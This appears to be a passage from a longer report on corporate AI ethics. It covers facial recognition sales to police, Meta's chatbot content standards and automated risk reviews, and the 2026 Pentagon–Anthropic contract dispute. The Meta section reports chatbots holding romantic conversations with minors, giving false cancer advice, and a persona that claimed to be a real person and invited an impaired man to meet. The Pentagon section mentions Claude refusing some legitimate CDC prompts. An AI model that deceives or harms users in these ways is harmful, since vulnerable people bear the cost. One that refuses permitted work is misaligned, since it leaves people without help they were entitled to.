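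Outside assessors would need to examine a random sample of products from trained and untrained teams, including products never submitted for review, because counting submissions would not be enough. Without knowing which teams had been trained, they would record the serious risks in each design, whether the team had found them, and what it did about them. The company would also record delays, cancellations and cases in which an executive launched a product against advice.

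The trial would have to be large. Suppose 20 per cent of untrained teams make a substantial change before launch to reduce harm, and the company wants to know whether training raises this to 30 per cent. It would need roughly 300 teams in each group. That is far more than took part in Google's workshop pilot, though a company of Microsoft's size might have enough.

The company could test enforcement at the same time. In half of the trained teams, managers' performance reviews would partly depend on whether they had submitted risky work for review and acted on the findings. If only those teams changed their products, the company would know that training needed to be backed by incentives for managers. It should commit in advance to publishing the results, because a company that finds no effect has an obvious reason not to report it.

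## Facial recognition: companies that withdrew and companies that kept selling

Some companies have refused to sell facial recognition to the police while others have kept selling it. Because police forces have had other suppliers, the technology is a good test of whether one company's refusal changes what happens outside that company. Axon, the main US supplier of police body cameras, decided against using the technology in 2019 but began testing it in 2025. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits within a few days of one another in June 2020.

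### Axon's outside ethics board

Axon, formerly called Taser after its stun weapon, set up an outside ethics board in 2018. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) lists eleven members, with backgrounds in computer science, law, civil liberties and policing. They advised on AI products that Axon was considering or developing, but had no power to approve or refuse them. Each member could receive up to $15,000 a year for two full meetings, and some declined the money or gave it away.

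Members signed limited non-disclosure agreements that covered unreleased products but let them speak freely about a product once it was public. In return, Axon promised to give them information and involve them early, before design changes became too expensive. Several civil rights advocates refused to join, partly because of the confidentiality terms. Even so, this board had more information and access than Google's short-lived external council of 2019.

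In early meetings, Axon said that it could not dictate how police forces used its products or monitor misuse. The board answered that the company already controlled some aspects of how they were used and could design products that were hard to abuse and easy to audit. It also told Axon to think of the public, not the police, as its real customer.

### The 2019 advice on body cameras

Axon was already working with face detection, which finds a face in a picture, and re-identification, which finds the same face again later in a video. It wanted both for a tool that blurs people's faces before police release footage, and the board supported that. The board objected to face matching, which compares a face with a database to identify the person.

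The board considered three uses of face matching on body cameras that it expected to be less controversial: identifying drivers who have forgotten their licences, finding missing people whose families have registered them, and spotting people on a local "most wanted" list. Each raised more difficulties than the board expected. Police could ask drivers for consent, for example, but people stopped by the police often feel unable to refuse. A wanted list could grow to include everyone with an open warrant, and most open warrants in the United States are for minor offences.

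The Axon AI Ethics Board concluded that face matching was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The software makes many more errors on footage from a moving camera in poor light than on posed photographs, and it performed worse on women, young people and people of colour. The board asked Axon to commit publicly to not developing face matching products. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, accepted the advice on 27 June 2019, as *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019) reports. The digital rights group EFF, whose employee Jeremy Gillula sat on the board, quoted Axon's wording, which ruled out face matching on its cameras only "at this time".

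Axon gave up little in the short term. It told the board that nobody at the company was then building face matching into a product, and that a body camera's battery could not have supported continuous scanning through a shift. Public opposition was also growing. In May, San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using the technology, and a California bill proposed to ban it on police cameras. But most US jurisdictions would have let Axon go ahead, and Quartz's *Axon, the maker of police body cams, won't pursue facial recognition* cites Smith as saying that competitors such as Motorola already sold facial recognition to police. The board probably did not stop an imminent launch, but it did get a public commitment and published reasons that people could later hold against the company.

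### Taser-armed drones

By 2022 Axon had asked the board's twelve members to consider a small pilot of a drone carrying a Taser. Police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot. Because Axon was free to ignore the vote, the board also set out the controls that a responsible pilot would need.

A few weeks later, on 2 June, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan. It wanted to station Taser-armed drones in schools and other public places, and surround those places with cameras that streamed live video. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board, told the investigative outlet The Markup that he had "begged" Smith to consult the board first, as the company's own operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

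Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they accused Axon of trading on the tragedies and said that drones had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings. They also credited the company with having listened in the past, when it kept face matching out of its products and withdrew a tool that collected data from social media. Axon announced the same day that it was halting the drone project (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*).

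The board's vote had not stopped Axon, but the resignations and bad publicity did within days. But advisory board members can use resignation as leverage only once, and those who left could no longer see what Axon might build next. The Markup reported in 2023 that Axon had since bought a maker of military drones. Axon has replaced the old board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council.

### The Edmonton trial

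In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face matching. About 50 officers used them, only in daylight. According to the Associated Press, the software looked for 6,341 people whom the police had flagged as violent, armed or otherwise high-risk, and 724 more with a serious criminal warrant. Officers did not learn of any match while on patrol, and trained staff reviewed the results later.

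Rick Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, described the 2019 decision as a pause. He argued that the software had become much more accurate, that oversight rules were clearer, and that police still wanted it. He called the trial field research rather than a product launch, and said that Axon had consulted its new advisory council. The 2019 board had not ruled out face matching if conditions improved, so the table compares the board's main conditions with the trial.

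| The board's condition in 2019 | The trial in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy, and equal performance across groups | Axon reports better accuracy, but concedes that distance, lighting and angle can affect accuracy more for darker-skinned people |
| A balance between false matches and missed matches that suits the use | Axon tunes the software to avoid false matches, even if it misses people on the list |
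| Limits built into the product to prevent misuse | The software discards faces that resemble nobody on the list, but each police force draws up its own list |
| An open, democratic process before adoption | The city's police commission reviewed the plan in September and did not object; police filed their privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial |
| Evidence of a real benefit before development | The trial was supposed to help supply it |

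Axon met the condition on error types and part of the condition on built-in limits. It had not shown that it met the first condition, which the board had treated as the minimum. Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon should publish its evaluations, and that neither police forces nor vendors should make this decision alone. He did not object to a pilot as such, but said this one lacked transparency and accountability: "They found an agency willing to go ahead and they're just going ahead."

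Alberta's privacy commissioner said that the police had not obtained approval for the trial. The police replied that the regulations required them to submit an assessment but not to wait for an answer (Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*). Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto, called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada (Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026)).

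A fault stopped the matching for a week, and the police asked for three more weeks. The police had not published their results by April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. In October, Axon (2026) announced the Body 5 camera, with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and a longer battery life. The announcement does not mention face matching, but the hardware limits that made it impractical in 2019 are easing.

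### The withdrawals of June 2020

After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, protests against police racism spread across the United States. Three large technology companies then announced limits, differing in scope, on selling facial recognition, which civil liberties groups had already campaigned against for years.

| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | What the pledge left open |
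|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 8 June | Offering general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software to any customer | No end date | Systems built for a particular purpose |
| Amazon, 10 June | Police use of facial recognition in Rekognition, its cloud service for analysing images | One year, extended in May 2021 until further notice | Use by organisations that search for trafficking victims and missing children |
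| Microsoft, 11 June | Selling facial recognition to US police departments | Until the country has a national law "grounded in human rights" | Federal agencies and police in other countries |

IBM gave up a whole product line, though it was a minor supplier in this market. Microsoft said when it made its pledge that it was not selling facial recognition to US police departments, so it gave up only future sales. Amazon already had police customers, including the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which had used Rekognition to search its mugshots for less than $10 a month. The office suspended the service after Amazon's announcement.

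The gaps in the pledges mattered later. In 2023 journalists revealed that IBM had won a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics system for the British Home Office, which police and immigration officers would use to match fingerprints and, eventually, photographs of faces. IBM replied that the system was not general-purpose, could not process video and was not for mass surveillance. This is consistent with the wording of its 2020 letter to Congress, but many people who read in 2020 that IBM was leaving facial recognition would not have expected it to build a face matching system for the police.

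Amazon faced a similar question in January 2024, when the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. The department said the project would search images and video for items such as weapons and nudity. Amazon said that its moratorium was still in force and that nothing in the disclosure showed a breach, because Rekognition has many functions that do not compare faces. Amazon's terms apply the moratorium to police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations.

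Microsoft tried to sell facial recognition to the US Drug Enforcement Administration in 2017 and 2018, according to emails that the American Civil Liberties Union published a week after the pledge. The pledge covered police departments and did not rule out such a sale. Microsoft has since written the restriction into its usage policies and extended it in places. In addition to its 2022 limits on face analysis, it barred police worldwide in 2024 from using its Azure OpenAI service for real-time facial recognition on body and dashboard cameras.

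Neither Amazon's extended moratorium nor Microsoft's pledge has an expiry date. Amazon had hoped a year would give Congress time to write rules. When Axon began its trial in December 2025, Congress had still not passed the law that Microsoft asked for.

### The companies that kept selling

Clearview AI, a New York company, is the best known of the remaining sellers. It has copied billions of photographs from websites and social media without asking the people in them. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets back similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared. Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, responded to the 2020 withdrawals by saying the company would keep serving the police. By Clearview's own count, US police had run about a million searches by early 2023 and two million by mid-2024. In September 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement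 (ICE) agreed to pay the company $3.75 million.

The Japanese company NEC sells more conventional systems, which search a customer's own records. Edmonton's police, who had one before the Axon trial, use it to search mugshots that they share with the police in Calgary. Edmonton Police Service's *Facial Recognition* reports that "hundreds" of agencies use the product. In January 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security named NEC as a supplier of Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets immigration officers photograph people in the street and search government databases for them. Officers had used the app more than 100,000 times since its introduction in 2025, according to a lawsuit that Illinois and Chicago filed that month.

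Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to test facial recognition body cams from Axon* notes that Idemia, a French company, supplies three police forces in Ontario. Corsight AI provided the software for Axon's trial and also supplied Essex Police in England. British police began testing live facial recognition on London's streets about a decade ago, and the Associated Press reported 1,300 arrests from its use in the two years to December 2025. That figure does not measure how many of those people the police would have found without it.

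These sales show that demand continued after the withdrawals, but not that Clearview or NEC took over business that IBM, Amazon or Microsoft had given up. Clearview already had hundreds of police customers before June 2020, and its main attraction is its collection of photographs, which none of those three companies offered. NEC was also an established supplier by then. To show that customers switched suppliers, one would need to find out what individual customers, such as the sheriff's office in Oregon, bought next.

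### Does a refusal only move the sale?

Many people inside and outside these companies think such refusals are pointless or even harmful. They argue that the police will simply buy the technology from a company without principles, and that the public will then get the same surveillance without the safeguards a more careful seller would have added. Rick Smith made a version of this argument in 2025, writing that facial recognition was already in use around the world and that "if anyone should be exploring it, it should be Axon".

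The argument depends on another seller being ready to supply much the same product. Several were ready to supply software for searching photographs. Body cameras are different because the software has to work with the camera, and few companies make cameras that large police forces buy. Axon dominates the US market. Its closest competitor, Motorola Solutions, told the Associated Press that it could add face matching to its cameras but, citing its own ethical principles, had "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people proactively. With both companies holding back, more than six years passed between Axon's refusal and its first trial.

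It is uncertain how much of that delay came from principle. Weak batteries and unreliable software would have held up any product for part of the time, and some cities had banned the technology. Smith says that police forces wanted it in 2019, but nobody knows how many would have paid for a version that worked badly. Still, the two leading suppliers did not sell the feature for six years, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a rival always steps in at once. Axon also suffered no obvious commercial harm, and in 2024 it beat Motorola to a contract for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's body cameras.

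The claim that the replacement will be a worse seller holds for some companies but not others. Privacy regulators in several countries have fined Clearview or ordered it to delete data, and it is hard to imagine Microsoft building the same product. But NEC and Idemia have ranked among the most accurate suppliers in tests by the US standards agency NIST. Amazon had not submitted Rekognition to those tests when it withdrew. Corsight's record is mixed. Essex Police temporarily stopped using its software after an assessment warned of possible demographic bias, while the British Standards Institution gave the company a mark of trust after an independent assessment, Biometric Update reports.

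A careful seller's safeguards also have to be strong enough to make a difference. The 2019 board wanted Axon to sell a product with a fixed range of uses, because police forces would find new uses for an open-ended tool. In Edmonton, the police chose whom to put on the watch list. If Axon sells the product on those terms, its involvement may reduce false matches but will do less to stop a force from adding people wanted for minor offences to the list.

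Less is known about whether Amazon's withdrawal raised prices. Rekognition was certainly cheap, and when a cheap supplier leaves, the remaining ones can in theory charge more, which may leave some small police forces without facial recognition. But this is conjecture, because no published comparison shows what former Amazon customers paid afterwards, and Clearview's and NEC's prices cover different products.

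Refusals have also given critics evidence to cite. After Axon, the leading maker of body cameras, published a finding that face matching was not fit for them, city councillors who opposed a purchase could cite the company as well as activists. Six years later, Friedman could use the same finding against Axon and ask for evidence that the problems had gone. But Smith presents the 2019 pause as a reason to trust Axon with the technology now, so a refusal can also make the eventual product more acceptable.

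New laws are harder to credit to the companies. San Francisco's ban came before any of these refusals, and the same campaigns put pressure on both legislators and companies. California did ban facial recognition in police body cameras later in 2019, but only for three years. When that ban expired at the start of 2023, Axon's own refusal was still in place, and it kept face matching off the company's cameras in the state for almost three more years. Axon then ended its refusal without needing anyone's permission. The European Union's ban on live face scanning by police in public places has exceptions for serious crimes such as kidnapping and terrorism, but it applies regardless of a supplier's principles.

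## Meta's chatbot rules and automated risk reviews

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, gave the people who trained its chatbots detailed written rules, some of which allowed the chatbots to flirt with children. Reuters revealed the rules in August 2025, a few months after NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of the risk assessments for changes to its apps.

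### The Content Risk Standards

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", is more than 200 pages long. Employees and contractors used it when building and training the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on the company's platforms. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved it, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta confirmed the document was genuine.

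The standards sort sample answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The table gives some of the limits that Reuters described.

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Romantic or sensual conversation; praise for a child's attractiveness | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Other hate speech |
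| Health | A false claim that crystals are a usual treatment for advanced colon cancer | Definitive advice, in words such as "I recommend" |
| Public figures | A false story about a living person's health, labelled as untrue | The same story without the label |
| Violence | A picture of an elderly person being punched or kicked | A picture showing death or gore |

In one example about children, the user says they are eight, although Meta offers these products only to people aged 13 and over. The passage on race was allowed under an exception to the ban on hate speech. The cancer example was acceptable because, according to the document, there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate" (Horwitz, 2025, *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*). Chats did begin with a warning that answers might be wrong.

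Meta's published responsible AI principles date from 2021 and have five headings: privacy and security, fairness and inclusion, robustness and safety, transparency and control, and accountability and governance. The passage on race in the chatbot standards is hard to reconcile with fairness and inclusion, and the passages on children are hard to reconcile with any ordinary idea of safety. But a contractor judging a chatbot's answer would get a clear ruling from the standards and little help from the headings.

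The standards also did not prohibit a chatbot from claiming to be a real person or suggesting a meeting. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke, exchanged messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. The chatbot flirted with him, assured him that it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died three days later. The chat carried a small "AI" label and an opening warning, which the chatbot's first few messages pushed off the screen. Horwitz found that the persona was still suggesting dates to users four months after the death.

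### How an example reaches users

An example in a training guide affects a product more directly than a principle, which several people usually have to interpret first. Typically, contractors read a user's message and the model's answer, look up the closest example and mark the answer as acceptable or unacceptable. Engineers then adjust the model so that it gives fewer answers like those the contractors rejected. They can also use the examples to test the next version.

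In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), the Reuters reporter described the standards as an operational document that Meta used to train its model. An answer could be "acceptable" without being good, as long as staff saw no need to change the model.

Suppose a 13-year-old writes to a chatbot and gets a romantic reply. A contractor checks the standards, sees that they allow such replies, and does not mark it as a fault, so the model gets no signal to avoid it. If engineers later test the model against the same standards, the reply passes.

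In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages. The standards may not have caused this, because a model can learn to flirt from its training text without any instruction. Some of the role-play was also more explicit than anything the standards are known to have allowed. But contractors who followed the standards had no reason to correct the milder replies.

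### Mistake or decision

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters the examples about children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said the policies prohibited content that sexualises children, and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta removed the passages allowing flirtation and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. It did not change the provisions on false information or romantic role-play with adults, and declined to release the revised document.

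Stone's explanation is possible, because an example in a document of more than 200 pages can contradict a general policy without every approver noticing. But the passages gave both the sample answers and the reason for accepting them, so they were more than a slip in wording.

Internal messages suggest that Meta had chosen to let teenagers have romantic conversations with chatbots. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained the messages for a lawsuit accusing Meta of failing to protect children from sexual material and propositions, according to a Reuters account of the filing in Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026). In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic chatbot characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that this sexualised minors.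 Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, wrote that sexual conversation might become teenagers' main use of the chatbots and asked whether Meta wanted its products known for that.

Two months later, an employee wrote that safety staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off. The generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. The messages also showed that staff were working on romantic chatbots for users under 18.

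The evidence about Zuckerberg is second-hand, because the documents cited in the filing include nothing he wrote. Stone also accused the state of cherry-picking. According to one message, Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. The reported messages do not show him approving romantic replies to an eight-year-old. They do show that safety specialists raised the risk to minors more than a year before Reuters did, and that the company overruled them on parental controls.

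Current and former employees said the standards reflected Meta's emphasis on getting people to use its chatbots more. Two people told Horwitz that Zuckerberg had scolded product managers in 2024 for releasing companions too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

### Inquiries, trials and new limits for teenagers

Within weeks, two US senators demanded the document. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) announced a Senate subcommittee investigation and asked for every version of the standards, who had approved them and how long they had been in force. In *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, Markey (2025) also asked Meta to bar everyone under 18 from its chatbots until it could show they were safe.

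Meta first blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, it suspended teenagers' access to AI companions altogether until it had built a new version.

At the trial, the state had evidence that the chatbots also broke rules Meta had kept. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who appeared as an expert witness, cited internal Meta tests in which the chatbots violated the company's content policies up to 67 per cent of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. This figure is the highest rate, and the average could be much lower.

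In March a jury decided that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set penalties of $375 million. A judge added $567 million in August after ruling that the company had created a public nuisance. Torrez said the state had also won a direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). Meta's lawyers had argued that the changes New Mexico wanted would violate free speech and duplicate existing protections, according to News From The States. The case covered much more than chatbots, so it is impossible to tell how much of the penalty related to them.

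Later that August, Meta settled a separate case with most other states over the design of Facebook and Instagram. It agreed to limit teenagers' daily use and to pay up to $17.1 billion (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta*, 2026), but admitted no liability. Torrez complained that the settlement did not include New Mexico's chatbot ban. Some state investigations of Meta remain open. The Colorado attorney general's letter listing them was not attached to the judgment (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them concern chatbots. Colorado's attorney general did call AI chatbots "a comparable concern" on the day of the settlement (Whitford and Miller, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, 2026).

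Meta continued to add controls to its general assistant, Meta AI. *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes alerts, introduced in July, for parents whose children discuss suicide or self-harm with the assistant. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October Meta let parents see the topics their children raised, but not the conversations. Parents could also restrict what teenagers did in the app, according to *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (MediaPost, 2026). In November Meta began extending its age detection worldwide. If the system estimates that a user is between 13 and 17, it moves them to a teen account even if they signed up as an adult, according to *Meta AI age detection feature is going global* (MobileSyrup, 2026).

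These changes partly meet requests that Meta's safety staff made in early 2024. The company made them after journalists, senators and a state prosecutor intervened, so they are weak evidence that its principles had any effect.

### Automating the risk reviews

Meta dissolved its Responsible AI unit in late 2023, a few months before it released the AI companions that worried its safety staff. Horwitz mentions the break-up while quoting Alison Lee, a researcher who had resigned from the unit shortly before. Keeping the unit might not have changed the chatbot rules. Meta still had a chief ethicist, who approved the rules, and child safety specialists, who objected to the product and lost the argument.

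The company also had reviewers who checked whether new features might threaten privacy, harm minors or spread false or harmful content. Privacy reviews had been compulsory under a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Until 2025, people did almost all of this work, and a product team could not release a feature until the reviewers approved it. Allyn and Bond (2025) obtained internal documents describing the plan to automate these reviews and reported on them in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*.

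Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the areas of risk and the requirements the team must meet. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met them. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but manual review is no longer the default, and product teams decide whether to ask for it. Microsoft also uses questionnaire answers to assign requirements automatically, but it still sends Sensitive Uses to a central team of specialists.

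For example, a team adding a new way to share videos might say in the questionnaire that teenagers can use the feature. The system could then require the team to block messages from adult strangers. If the team overlooks that strangers can also find teenagers through the comments, the questionnaire may not cover that risk. A human reviewer might have asked about it, but could also have missed it if rushed.

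Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers were not privacy experts and had little incentive to prioritise privacy. He said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch products. A former executive expected automating the risk reviews to speed up releases and reduce opposition to harmful ones. An employee close to the reviews called the plan "fairly irresponsible".

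Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". According to its internal documents, however, the company was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Decisions about users in the European Union, where platforms face stricter legal duties, were to stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

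There is a reasonable case for automation. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, said that software could cut duplicated work and that people can only review so much, but she wanted human checks on the system. Automating routine reviews could give reviewers more time for difficult ones, provided the company keeps enough reviewers and the software correctly identifies the difficult cases.

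Meta began using the system more widely in April and May 2025. Outsiders can't judge the system without knowing how often the audits found a missed risk and how many projects people still reviewed, and the NPR report contains neither figure. The 2026 settlement with the states does require an independent auditor to check the new protections for teenagers.

### When staff follow a bad rule

A company can detect that staff or a chatbot broke a rule by comparing their behavior with its text. Meta did this in internal tests that counted violations of its content policies. The usual remedies are better training, more testing, and consequences for managers who launch a product despite violations.

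None of these helps when the rule itself is bad. A contractor who accepted a romantic reply to a child was applying the standards correctly, and stricter enforcement would have made contractors accept such replies more consistently. The written rules did guide the work, so the standards were not decoupled from the product. Any decoupling happened earlier, when Meta's staff turned a general policy against sexualising children into examples that allowed it.

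Automated reviews could make such a mistake harder to catch. If the software checks a feature against the company's written requirements, it will approve whatever they allow, whereas a person reading the example about an eight-year-old might refuse to apply it. But human staff approved the standards, perhaps because some read only the parts that concerned their department or accepted that the company wanted romantic chatbots.

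Meta removed the passages on children only after an outsider had read them. In the comment *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, the software developer Willison (2025) called for more openness because such documents are among the best guides to how an AI system will behave. Companies have reason to keep some details private, since people seeking harmful answers could use the examples to find gaps. They could still publish the rules on children and health, and show the rest in confidence to outside specialists who are free to say publicly that they object.

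## The Pentagon contracts of 2026

In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, pressed its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on two uses, and the Pentagon excluded it. OpenAI accepted the demand, then renegotiated parts of its deal after a public backlash. Google also accepted, under terms that mention the same two uses but don't forbid them.

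### The contracts of July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Sam Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four contracts also provide for information sharing between the company and the Pentagon, so the companies were doing more than selling finished software. The prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

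US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons would attack without a person deciding to. These were Anthropic's two red lines. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while both prohibitions were in force, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

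### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, extended the demand to every supplier by ordering the department to put "any lawful use" into all contracts for AI services. The order appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

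Under an "any lawful use" clause, the law replaces the supplier's usage policy as the limit on what the customer may do. This matters most where the law allows something the supplier would refuse. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that US agencies can lawfully buy data about Americans from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance. An agency might, for example, buy location records for millions of phones and ask a model to work out who attends which place of worship. If that is legal, the clause permits it, but Anthropic's policy would forbid it.

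### Anthropic's refusal

From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Better models could remove that objection. On surveillance, he wrote that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address". This objection would become stronger as models improved.

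Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. It is hard to see how the same company could be both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

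### When the designation took effect

Accounts of the designation give different dates because the government acted in stages. On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth said he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

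The formal decision came on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. Hegseth relied on two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, allows the defence secretary to exclude risky suppliers from national security systems. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, cited in the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

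Talks continued after the formal decision of 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The California court dates that order to 5 March, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March.

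### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth argued mainly that military decisions should rest with the armed forces, which answer under the law to an elected president and Congress. In his view, Anthropic's unelected executives were trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

As a practical example, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to a red line if the Pentagon called them in real time to ask. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander can hardly wait for a supplier's approval in the middle of an operation. The government also cited a 2025 incident in which a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a similar refusal during combat might do harm before anyone could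 correct it.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) made a similar case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration. He objected to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of an essential AI system "reserves control over lawful military uses".

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. They do not justify barring companies that sell to the military from using Claude for unrelated civilian work. Anthropic also denied wanting a say over operations, and Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

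In February 2026, capable AI companies did not all have the same red lines. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. His argument would be stronger if every capable company had the same red lines, because a few executives could then stop an elected government from doing things its laws permit.

### Two courts

Anthropic brought two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism of the government, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond before acting.

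The government's written case for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic cannot alter a model, shut it down or see what users ask it once it is on the Pentagon's systems. Lin also noted that in April, officials had discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cybersecurity, which made little sense if they feared sabotage.

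The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. On 8 April it declined to suspend the exclusion, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a national security risk, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. It also concluded that Hegseth had not violated the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

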